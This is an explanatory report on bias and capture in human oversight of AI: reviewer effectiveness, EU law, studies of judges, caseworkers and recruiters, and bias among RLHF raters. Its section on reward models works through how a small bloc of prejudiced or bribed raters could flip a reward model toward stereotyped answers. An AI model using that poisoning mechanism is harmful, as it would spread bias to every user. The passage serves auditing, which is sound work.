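# Bias and capture in human oversight of AI, and how audits detect them

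## What human oversight of AI is, and how it can go wrong

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system, catch its faulty or harmful outputs and can intervene. Banks, hospitals, welfare offices and software companies use it where they want a machine's speed but also want a person to be accountable for the outcome. That person, called the reviewer, may approve or reject individual outputs, moderate content, or rate outputs that a developer then uses for training. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's recommendation.

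Oversight can fail without anyone noticing. A reviewer may treat similar people differently, trust the AI too much, or serve someone other than the people they are supposed to protect. One way to detect these failures is an external audit, in which the decisions are examined by a body that neither made them nor answers to those who did.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as monitoring what an AI system does and intervening when something is wrong. Interventions can range from correcting one output to retraining the system. They consider the most serious failure to be an illusion of control, in which a reviewer is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it.

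### Three reviewing jobs

A loan officer reviews each application with a credit model's recommendation, a score and perhaps a few reasons. The officer can read the whole file, phone the applicant and override the model, and the bank lends nothing until the officer decides. But the officer sees files one at a time. If the model turns down too many applicants from one district, each refusal looks ordinary, and the officer never learns which of those applicants would have repaid.

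A contractor rates chatbot answers for safety. The screen shows a user's question, one or two candidate answers and a set of guidelines. The contractor scores the answers or picks the better one, and the developer uses many such ratings to adjust how the model behaves. A low rating does not withdraw an answer or delay a release. It affects the model later, in combination with other raters' judgments, and that effect reaches every user.

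An engineer supervises an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps by running commands and editing files. The agent pauses before certain steps and shows the engineer the proposed command, often with a description of its purpose. The engineer can refuse the step or halt the whole run, and so can prevent harm before it happens. But the engineer may not have followed the earlier steps, and may have to rely on the agent's account of why the next one is necessary.

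### What makes a reviewer effective

The most useful checklist for oversight jobs comes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. To avert a risk, a person must have an action available that would avert it, know enough to choose that action, be able to carry it through, and want to do so. They call these conditions causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, and hold that a reviewer is effective if and only if all four are met.

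Causal power means that the reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer whose stop button does not work lacks this power. Organisations can also take it away from reviewers who formally have it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used a profiling algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisors had the formal authority to override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

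Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what an intervention would achieve. This knowledge need not be perfect, but London police had far too little of it when they tried live facial recognition. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence that they judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. An officer who overestimates the system's accuracy that much has little reason to check a match.

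Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion, drugs and boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind is bound to wander. Replacing the employee would not solve the problem, because the job itself is badly designed.

Fitting intentions means that the reviewer wants to do what the role is for. The same paper's clearest example of failure is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Conflicts of interest can do similar damage without any malice. A recruiter who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best-scoring candidates will sometimes find that the two duties conflict. Better tools do not easily give reviewers fitting intentions.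 *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to job design, says that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions, though satisfying work might make good intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. They think it makes the four conditions more likely to be met, because a competent reviewer knows what to do and can do it. An organisation can use the list to decide what to check, but they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

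### Four faults behind one wrong approval

When a reviewer gets something wrong, the cause matters more than the single error, because it determines which errors will follow.

The mildest cause is random inconsistency: the same reviewer would decide the same case differently on another day, for no reason connected with the case. Reviewer bias is a systematic difference in how a reviewer treats comparable cases because of who or what they concern, a fault that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied by experiment. Incompetence means that the reviewer lacks the knowledge or skill to tell a faulty output from a sound one. In deliberate capture, someone bends the role to serve an interest other than that of the people it ought to protect. (Capture in the wider sense also includes a role that serves no one because its holder cannot do the job, so incompetence can produce it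 with no culprit at all.)

Suppose a self-employed builder applies for a loan. The application counts one contract twice, which inflates the builder's income. The credit model recommends approval and the loan officer approves. Any of these accounts would explain it:

- The officer usually spots double entries, and missed this one at the end of a long afternoon.
- The officer reads contracts line by line when the applicant has a foreign name and skims them otherwise. This builder got the skim.
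- The officer has never learnt to read the accounts of self-employed people and would have missed the entry on any afternoon.
- The branch manager, whose bonus depends on the volume of lending, has let staff know that blocking an approval will harm their careers. The officer saw the double entry and signed.

The four approvals are identical in the bank's records, each with one recommendation, one signature and one time stamp. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a single decision will rarely reveal a psychological bias, since proof usually takes several data points. The same is true of the other faults. Over a few hundred files, random misses should scatter, while biased misses cluster in one group of applicants. An incompetent officer's misses cluster in one type of case, whoever the applicant is. Captured decisions tend to favour whoever did the capturing,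 so threat modelling, which lists in advance who might attack a system and how, can help an auditor decide where to look.

The remedies differ too. A course on the accounts of self-employed people would help the third officer but not the fourth, who already saw the error. The faults can also overlap, because a manager who wants no objections may find it simplest to appoint reviewers who are unable to raise them.

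Two other tendencies can contribute to these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. Both concern the source of a recommendation, whereas reviewer bias concerns the person or thing the case is about. Reviewer bias can occur together with these tendencies, for instance when a reviewer trusts the model's refusals for one group and doubts them for another.

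Reviewer bias also shows a weakness in the four conditions. The racist admissions officer clearly lacks fitting intentions. But the loan officer who skims some files and studies others may sincerely want to be fair, may know the rules, and may never have noticed the difference. That officer would pass an interview about motives, and only a comparison of decisions would give reason to doubt their fairness.

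### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current text. Providers, the companies that develop a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article defines as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". For certain biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless national or EU law considers this disproportionate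 in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

Most of this matches the four conditions. The power to reverse or stop gives overseers causal power, and understanding and interpretation give them epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues point out that fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the text. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. A provider could therefore satisfy Article 14 and still supply the system to a bank whose reviewers are prejudiced or captured. Other laws, such as those on discrimination, may cover those reviewers, but Article 14 does not.

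Another difficulty is that Article 14 places the duty about automation bias on the provider, while the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls many of its causes, such as workload, time pressure and training. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a notice to print in the manual. Reviewers who learn to distrust the machine may also override sound outputs, which harms the people concerned.

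None of this is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were delayed. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I. Credit assessment is among the Annex III uses that moved from August 2026, the National Law Review reports. The amending law did not change the wording of Article 14, but it exempts systems already on the market before the new dates unless their design later changes significantly, and it sets a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

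Among the reviewers described above, Article 14 most clearly covers the loan officer. It covers the engineer only if the agent is used in a high-risk field. It probably does not cover the contractor, because the article concerns systems in use and the contractor works on one still in training.

An older EU privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (*Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). Such decisions are allowed if the person expressly consents, if they are necessary for a contract, or if the law authorises them. The organisation must then protect the person in other ways, which may include a right to human intervention (Ireland's Data Protection Commission, *Your rights in relation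 to automated decision making, including profiling*).

Read literally, the word "solely" means that any human signature takes a decision outside Article 22, and Green warns that this gives organisations a reason to add a person who merely rubber-stamps decisions. The EU's Court of Justice has partly closed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplied scores to banks, which then made the lending decisions. The Court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision in so far as banks give it a determining role, according to the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The ruling could therefore apply to a bank whose loan officers nearly always follow the score. The European Commission later proposed to change Article 22, but a draft compromise among the member states dropped the change, according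 to the campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026).

### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Green's larger objection is that such rules can do harm. He collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input. He found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can provide the oversight required. Most of the evidence he reviewed suggests that they can't. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

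Green also concludes from this that a reviewer who cannot catch errors still makes the system look safe. He cites the child welfare department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which defended its screening algorithm by claiming "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because its workers used their own discretion. Similarly, the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges remained free to weigh them. In each case, the presence of a person helped justify a tool without fixing its flaws. When something goes wrong, blame can shift from the vendor or agency to the employee who signed off.

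Ten of the 41 documents concern criminal justice and child welfare tools in the United States that Green chose because they were controversial, so the sample is not representative of rules worldwide. That weakens any claim about how common the problem is, but it has less effect on the argument about legitimacy, which requires only that officials sometimes defend a tool in this way.

Defenders of oversight reply that people bring things a model lacks, such as knowledge of the case. A model applies the rules it has, but an official may meet an applicant whose circumstances the rules don't cover. Green accepts much of this. He sets out the case for discretion himself and notes an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues add that good design can put human judgment where it is most useful. In one method, the machine produces a set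 of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability, and a person chooses only when the set holds more than one. On certain tasks, this made joint decisions more accurate.

Human oversight also provides accountability, since an applicant can demand reasons from an official and a court can question one. But naming an official on a form is not enough to make them accountable. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated drone crash that fits this view. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. An organisation that holds a reviewer to account when they had no meaningful choice has merely found someone to blame, which is close to what Green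 feared.

The reply therefore holds for only some reviewing jobs, and the remaining dispute is about who must show whether it holds for a given job. Green would put the burden on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions, and then win public approval. Article 14 requires a design that enables effective oversight, but it does not explicitly require a trial in which the reviewers show that they can catch the system's errors.

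## Checking whether reviewers add their own prejudice

A prejudiced reviewer can accept a model's advice when it fits what they already believe and override it when it doesn't. This habit, called selective override, can turn even-handed recommendations into unfair decisions.

Suppose a credit model assesses 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and recommends approving 500 in each group. A human reviewer readily believes that a rejected applicant from group A deserves another chance and that an approved applicant from group B is a risk. So the reviewer reverses 20% of the rejections in group A but only 8% in group B, and 4% of the approvals in group A but 10% in group B.

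| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals recommended by the model | 500 | 500 |
| Rejections the reviewer turns into approvals | 100 | 40 |
| Approvals the reviewer turns into rejections | 20 | 50 |
| Final approvals | 580 (58%) | 490 (49%) |

The reviewer created the whole nine-point gap, but several common checks would miss it. Testing the model alone shows equal approval rates. Counting overrides doesn't reveal the problem either, because the reviewer overrides 12% of the recommendations for A and 9% of those for B, and so seems to interfere less with B. The gap comes from the direction of the overrides. In group A, 100 of the 120 overrides helped the applicant, compared with 40 of the 90 in group B.

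The result also passes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment practice that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 49 to 58, or 0.84. Yet the gap would be statistically significant, because chance very rarely produces one this large among 2,000 applicants.

Complaints are unlikely to expose the problem either. Six of the nine points arise because the reviewer overturns the model's rejections more often for group A. A rejected B applicant got the same answer the model gave, and has no way of knowing that the reviewer approved similar people in group A whom the model had also rejected.

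These figures don't prove prejudice, because rejected A applicants may more often have had a good explanation that the model could not take into account. But an auditor can sort the overrides by group and direction to see which files to compare.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how professionals treat fair and unfair advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received a loan of about €4, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how every applicant had performed.

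The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model. The "fair" models predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models, which also used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The generic models were about 91–92% accurate and the fair models 84.5%, but the researchers did not check either kind on a separate set of applicants.

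Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The researchers gave 460 of them no AI, 474 a fair AI and 477 a generic AI. Each professional first stated which characteristics they preferred in an applicant. Those with an AI then saw its grade for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

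The researchers told professionals using the generic, discriminatory AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and told those using the fair AI that relying on it would prevent this. Even so, there was no detectable difference in how much the two groups followed the AI.

The AI's advice changed whom the professionals chose. Without it, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but their nationality bias did not shrink. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. A warning was evidently not enough to make them discount the advice.

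Still, they followed the AI only loosely. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

That reading explains why the professionals gave up money they could have earned. But the term could mislead someone in charge of oversight, because advice can do harm even when people mostly resist it. The generic AI reversed the direction of the gender bias among people who often ignored its advice. The paper's introduction is closer to this view, since it treats both excessive influence and biased overriding as relevant.

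According to the paper's conclusion, the professionals overrode the fair AI in favour of candidates who matched their own preferences, and followed the generic AI more often when its output matched those preferences. However, the preferences affected their choices equally strongly with a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. The researchers had worried that a prejudiced person might use an unbiased score as a baseline and then discriminate more precisely, but they found no sign of this.

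Reviewers may therefore override the AI selectively without being especially hostile to advice they dislike. A reviewer who gives some weight to the AI and some to their own preferences will agree with the AI when the two coincide and sometimes override it when they conflict. If this is how reviewers decide, making the model fair removes the model's share of the bias but leaves the reviewer's share unchanged.

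The experiment was artificial in that the stakes were a few euros and nobody could phone an applicant or read a reference. But follow-up interviews with 13 participants suggest that real workplaces add other pressures. The participants saw themselves as representing their employer, and they put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two clashed. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on how their decisions turned out. The Joint Research Centre's own summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

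### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Court records show what happens when the stakes are real. In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants whom the state's risk score rated as low or moderate risk. A defendant without money bail can go home before trial without paying. Judges could already see the risk rating, which came from 12 yes-or-no questions about matters such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. Just before the law, 90% of cases had a low or moderate rating, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32% of these, according to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*

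*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared how bail decisions changed for defendants with low or moderate risk scores and for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. The new advice made lenient bail 17.5 percentage points more likely for white defendants and 9.4 points more likely for Black defendants. Before the law, judges treated Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores about equally, but afterwards the white defendants were 10 points more likely to receive lenient bail.

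Some gap would have appeared even if every judge had followed the advice, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average. Albright estimates that gap at 3.3 points across all defendants, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

The racial gap Green described, between defendants with the same score, can arise across a state without much unequal treatment by any one judge. In Kentucky, most of the racial difference came from variation between judges. It shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant when Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the law. On average, a judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded 4.1 points less to the recommendation.

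An auditor who examined these judges one at a time might therefore miss that Black defendants in Kentucky were less likely to benefit from the reform than white defendants with the same score. Most of the judges might seem even-handed individually, and many would not be biased under a strict definition of reviewer bias.

The likely reason is blame. As McKay explains, a bail mistake is visible only when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear in court, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done. The recommendation let judges share the blame for a bad release with the legislature. Albright suggests that judges, who are elected in Kentucky, may have felt less protected by the recommendation in racially mixed places. But the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant once the analysis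 includes whether the county is rural, so some other difference between rural and urban counties could be responsible.

The April 2025 version of Albright's paper leaves the racial analysis out of its main text and puts the overall effect on borderline cases at 30–40%, down from 50%. The racial finding has some independent support. Albright reports that Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the same reform also traced the growing disparity to differences between courts.

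Virginia gives more reason to suspect prejudice. The state introduced risk assessment for felony sentencing so that judges would divert low-risk offenders from prison. Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But according to the abstract of Stevenson's 2021 talk at Harvard, the prison population did not fall, despite explicit instructions that it should.

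Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the judges departed from the advice in systematic ways. According to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), *Man and Machine*, age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures, while race predicted departures toward longer sentences for Black defendants.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this may reflect bias against an out-group. In their abstract, Stevenson and Doleac describe the departures as a whole more cautiously, saying they suggest that judges' objectives differed from the algorithm's. For instance, a judge may believe that someone with a job deserves a second chance whatever their risk of reoffending. That is a defensible reason for leniency, but it is much harder to think of a defensible reason for giving longer sentences to defendants of a particular race. Race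 may instead have been correlated with some feature of the cases that the researchers could not measure.

Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest that strictly following the risk score in Virginia would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, but slightly increased reoffending. The talk abstract also reports racial disparities in the risk score itself.

Giving judges an algorithm does not always change racial outcomes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges followed its recommendations about 70% of the time, but their error rates were no different from those of judges without it, and this held across race and gender. The trial measured the effect of adding the tool, so any unfairness the judges already had would have remained.

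### When overrides narrow a gap

In Allegheny County's child welfare department, whose defence of its algorithm Green criticised, the workers' discretion does seem to have reduced racial disparity.

The county's tool gives each reported child a score from 1 to 20, which estimates how likely the child is to be reported again or placed in foster care within two years. The caseworker who takes the call makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides whether to investigate the family. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the actual decisions from 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child who scored 15 or more.

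| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

The published figures imply that workers departed from the hypothetical rule for a little over a third of the children in each racial group. As in the loan example, the direction of the overrides matters much more than their number. Workers spared about 22% of Black children an investigation that the rule would have required, and added an investigation for about 13%. For white children, the two figures were nearly equal, at about 18% and 19%.

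To find out why, the researchers watched and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors. The staff considered the whole report and allowed for what they saw as the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes one worker who looked at criminal records only for signs of drug abuse and thought a prison term from ten years ago had no bearing on the family's present situation. If old records raise the scores of Black families more often, such a worker could narrow the racial gap without intending to.

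Several facts complicate this comparison. The county never let the tool decide alone. The cut-off of 15 produces one of the largest gaps of those the researchers tried, although workers narrowed the gap at the other cut-offs too. Until December 2017, a software fault also showed workers wrong scores in some cases. Because the researchers used corrected scores, some apparent disagreements with the tool were not disagreements with the scores workers saw. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations with updated data from the county and found that the main results held.

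A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer. If children in one group face greater danger, a higher rate of investigation may be justified for that group. The tool was better than the workers at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict, but Cheng and colleagues argue that those outcomes are an incomplete test of the workers' decisions because the workers had different goals.

The choice of comparison matters just as much, because an auditor with only one baseline would see only part of what happened. The gap was less than half what the tool alone would have produced, but only about two points smaller than in the workers' own earlier decisions, and the tool may have caused that second reduction. Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026) found that introducing the tool reduced the differences between Black and white children, both in screening decisions and in removals from home. The two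 findings are compatible, since the workers may have offset some of the tool's disparity and still made decisions with a smaller gap than they did without it.

*Better Together?* (2025), a separate field experiment in child protection, also found that an algorithm can improve human decisions. When workers had access to the algorithm, the racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children fell. This may be because a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children rather than with a stereotype.

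Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, provide another favourable case. For each vacancy, an AI recommends 100 candidates to them. The recruiters may look through this list or ignore it, and then search the CV database themselves. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex.

The researchers measured fairness by dividing a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so 1 means equal chances. The ratio was 0.70 for the AI's top recommendations, 0.81 for recruiters who ignored the AI, and 0.85 for those who looked at its list before searching. It also rose with the attention recruiters gave candidates, from those whose CVs they only saw in the results to those they contacted.

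Recruiters chose when to use the AI, often based on the job's difficulty and industry, so the vacancies with and without AI may not be comparable. It is better to compare scores within the vacancies where recruiters used it. In those vacancies, the AI's top recommendations scored 0.71, the candidates whom recruiters contacted from its list scored 0.79, and the recruiters' own later searches scored 0.88.

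None of these ratios accounts for who was qualified for each job. They compare the selected candidates with everyone in the database, so a run of vacancies for electricians could lower the ratio even if recruiters weren't prejudiced. The study also provides little evidence about how recruiters behave when they can see an applicant's gender, because Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from them.

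### Why the results differ

None of these studies isolated the conditions that make overrides fair or unfair, so any explanation of the differences is tentative. Overrides may pull decisions back towards what people would have decided without the model. If so, they would reduce bias when the model is more biased than its reviewers and add bias when it is less biased.

This fits part of the evidence, since both Allegheny's tool and Jobindex's AI produced larger gaps than the people who used them. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in both places people working with the AI had a smaller gap than either people or the AI alone. In Kentucky, the gap after the reform was larger than both the earlier gap and the gap that full obedience would have produced. So an auditor can't predict how fair the model and the reviewers will be together by testing them separately.

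It seems to matter what reviewers know that the AI doesn't. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the fair AI was designed to ignore gender and nationality, and the professionals had no other information that it lacked. When they overrode it, they could only be weighing the same facts differently or taking gender or nationality into account. Allegheny's workers, by contrast, could use the details of the report and judge whether an old record was still relevant.

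But extra information is useful only if it is relevant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of 62 bail judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

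An organisation can ask reviewers to record the fact that justified each override and that the model didn't have. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly propose reviewing overrides for bias and limiting them to factors that only a person can judge. A written reason may be an excuse, but an auditor can check whether the reviewer accepts the same reason for everyone.

Incentives may also matter. A Kentucky judge who releases the wrong person could face a public scandal. A Jobindex recruiter contacts around 15 to 25 people for each vacancy and risks little by including one more. In Allegheny, a caseworker and a supervisor both consider each report, and supervisors must document their reasons for overriding the tool's highest scores. Shared decisions and written reasons might restrain prejudice, though Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

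Hiding a characteristic from reviewers is a more direct safeguard, but it can make an audit harder. Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account. Kaya and Bogers then had to infer the missing data from first names, which worked well for gender but left some people unclassified. An organisation that wants to both hide a characteristic and audit for bias has to keep the data where auditors can use it but reviewers cannot see it.

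## Checking the people whose ratings train the model

A prejudiced contractor who rates a chatbot's answers can affect everyone who uses it, because the ratings help train the model. The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, people rank several answers to the same request. Second, if more than one person judged an answer, the developer pools their judgments. Third, the developer uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that can score any answer. Fourth, the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

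Prejudice can enter at each of these steps, or earlier, when someone writes the guideline raters use to judge what a good answer is.

### From the guideline to the released system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for jokes about a Muslim colleague. In answer A, the chatbot declines to joke about religion and offers harmless office jokes. Answer B is a string of stereotypes.

If the guideline lists slurs and threats as harmful but leaves out stereotypes, a conscientious rater may prefer a response that contains a stereotype because it does what the user asked. Comparing raters with one another won't reveal this fault, since they all follow the same guideline. The developer's quality checks may even help it persist. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". According to Coyne, they used 75% agreement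 with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. Such a test screens out careless raters, but it can also screen out someone who sees a harm that the researchers overlooked, and it can miss a narrow prejudice. A rater who agreed with the researchers on everything except questions about one religion would score 90% if those questions made up a tenth of the test.

There is some evidence that written policies have blind spots. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, compared raters trained in a safety policy with a demographically diverse group on 1,000 AI-generated images. Judged against the diverse group, the policy-trained raters missed a larger share of the biased images than of the violent or sexually explicit ones. But the researchers deliberately favoured images on which the policy-trained raters had disagreed. They also didn't know those raters'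 backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether the policy or the people caused the difference.

Raters bring their own prejudices to the next step. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes how OpenAI's contractors read a real user's request, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of answers. Their guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", which leaves a lot to each rater's judgment. The contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's past use of the chatbot, which may include where the user lives. A rater could decide that a curt answer is good enough for a user in one country but not in another.

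The method of pooling ratings determines whose view counts when raters disagree. The reward model then applies the pooled view to answers that nobody rated, so a prejudice in a few thousand ratings can affect millions of conversations.

Reward models can also be biased. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven openly available ones on questions from opinion surveys. The models differed in how closely they matched public opinion overall, but they tended to match the same groups best, notably people from the American South with less formal education. Some also gave their highest scores to stereotyped answers. Elle found no sign that instructions in the prompt could remove these biases. Companies' private reward models may behave differently, but auditors still have reason to test the reward model as well as the ratings.

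Some developers have no separate reward model to test. Coyne notes that one popular method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot directly on the ratings. In another, constitutional AI, a model ranks the answers by principles that people have chosen. Whoever writes those principles has even more influence than someone who writes guidelines for raters, because there are no human raters to notice a bad rule.

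### How a small bloc can reverse a preference

Developers commonly train reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The formula gives 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. When raters prefer A in a share p of their comparisons, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(p / (1 − p)).

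Suppose ordinary raters prefer A, the answer without stereotypes, 60% of the time, while a bloc of prejudiced raters prefers it 10% of the time. If the bloc supplies a share b of the ratings, the pooled preference for A is 0.6(1 − b) + 0.1b.

| Bloc's share of ratings | Pooled preference for A | Score difference, r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 |
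| 30% | 45% | −0.20 |

If the bloc supplies 20% of the ratings, the two answers tie and the reward model doesn't discourage stereotypes. At 30%, the reward model favors stereotypes, even though the other 70% of ratings come from people who usually prefer A.

The bloc can do this because its members feel strongly and the other raters are almost evenly split. If ordinary raters preferred A 90% of the time, the bloc would need half of all ratings to force a tie. Prejudiced raters are therefore most dangerous on contested questions, where an auditor would expect disagreement anyway.

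The bloc's influence on a topic depends on its share of the ratings on that topic, not its share of the workforce. Thirty people among 1,000 raters could reverse the result if they supplied 30% of the comparisons about Muslims. In Project Lily, contractors chose their own tasks from a dashboard, though Cox reports that they saw the user's request only after choosing. A system that showed them the topic first would let raters with strong views concentrate on the topics where their ratings matter most.

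Someone might create a bloc on purpose by bribing raters or planting insiders. But raters who share a prejudice or misread the guideline in the same way would have the same effect on the scores.

### How ratings vary with who gives them

Researchers have known for some years that raters' backgrounds and attitudes affect their ratings. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, cites *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap and colleagues, 2022), one of several studies that linked people's political or racial attitudes to how toxic they considered a text, including texts in African American English. In 2023, Aroyo and colleagues released DICES, a dataset that treats disagreement as useful information about safety. One part contains 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people.

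Later work shows that the differences are not all in the same direction. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, asked 828 people in the United States whether posts would be toxic to the group each post mentioned. Each of the 6,822 posts got three ratings from members of that group and three from other people. The two groups of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none than missed harm that members recognised, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews. With posts about Asians, they more often missed harm. A developer who relied on outsiders could therefore train a model that protects some groups too much and others too little.

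The 27.5% probably overstates the effect of group membership. With only three ratings on each side, some disagreement would arise by chance, and the raters agreed only moderately in general. But the overall difference between members and outsiders was statistically significant, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The original posts were also machine-generated, and real ones might divide people differently.

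*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 1,000 images and 637 diverse raters as Rastogi and colleagues. It reports how harmful the raters found the images, on a scale from 0 to 4, and how harmful they thought others would find them.

| Raters | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
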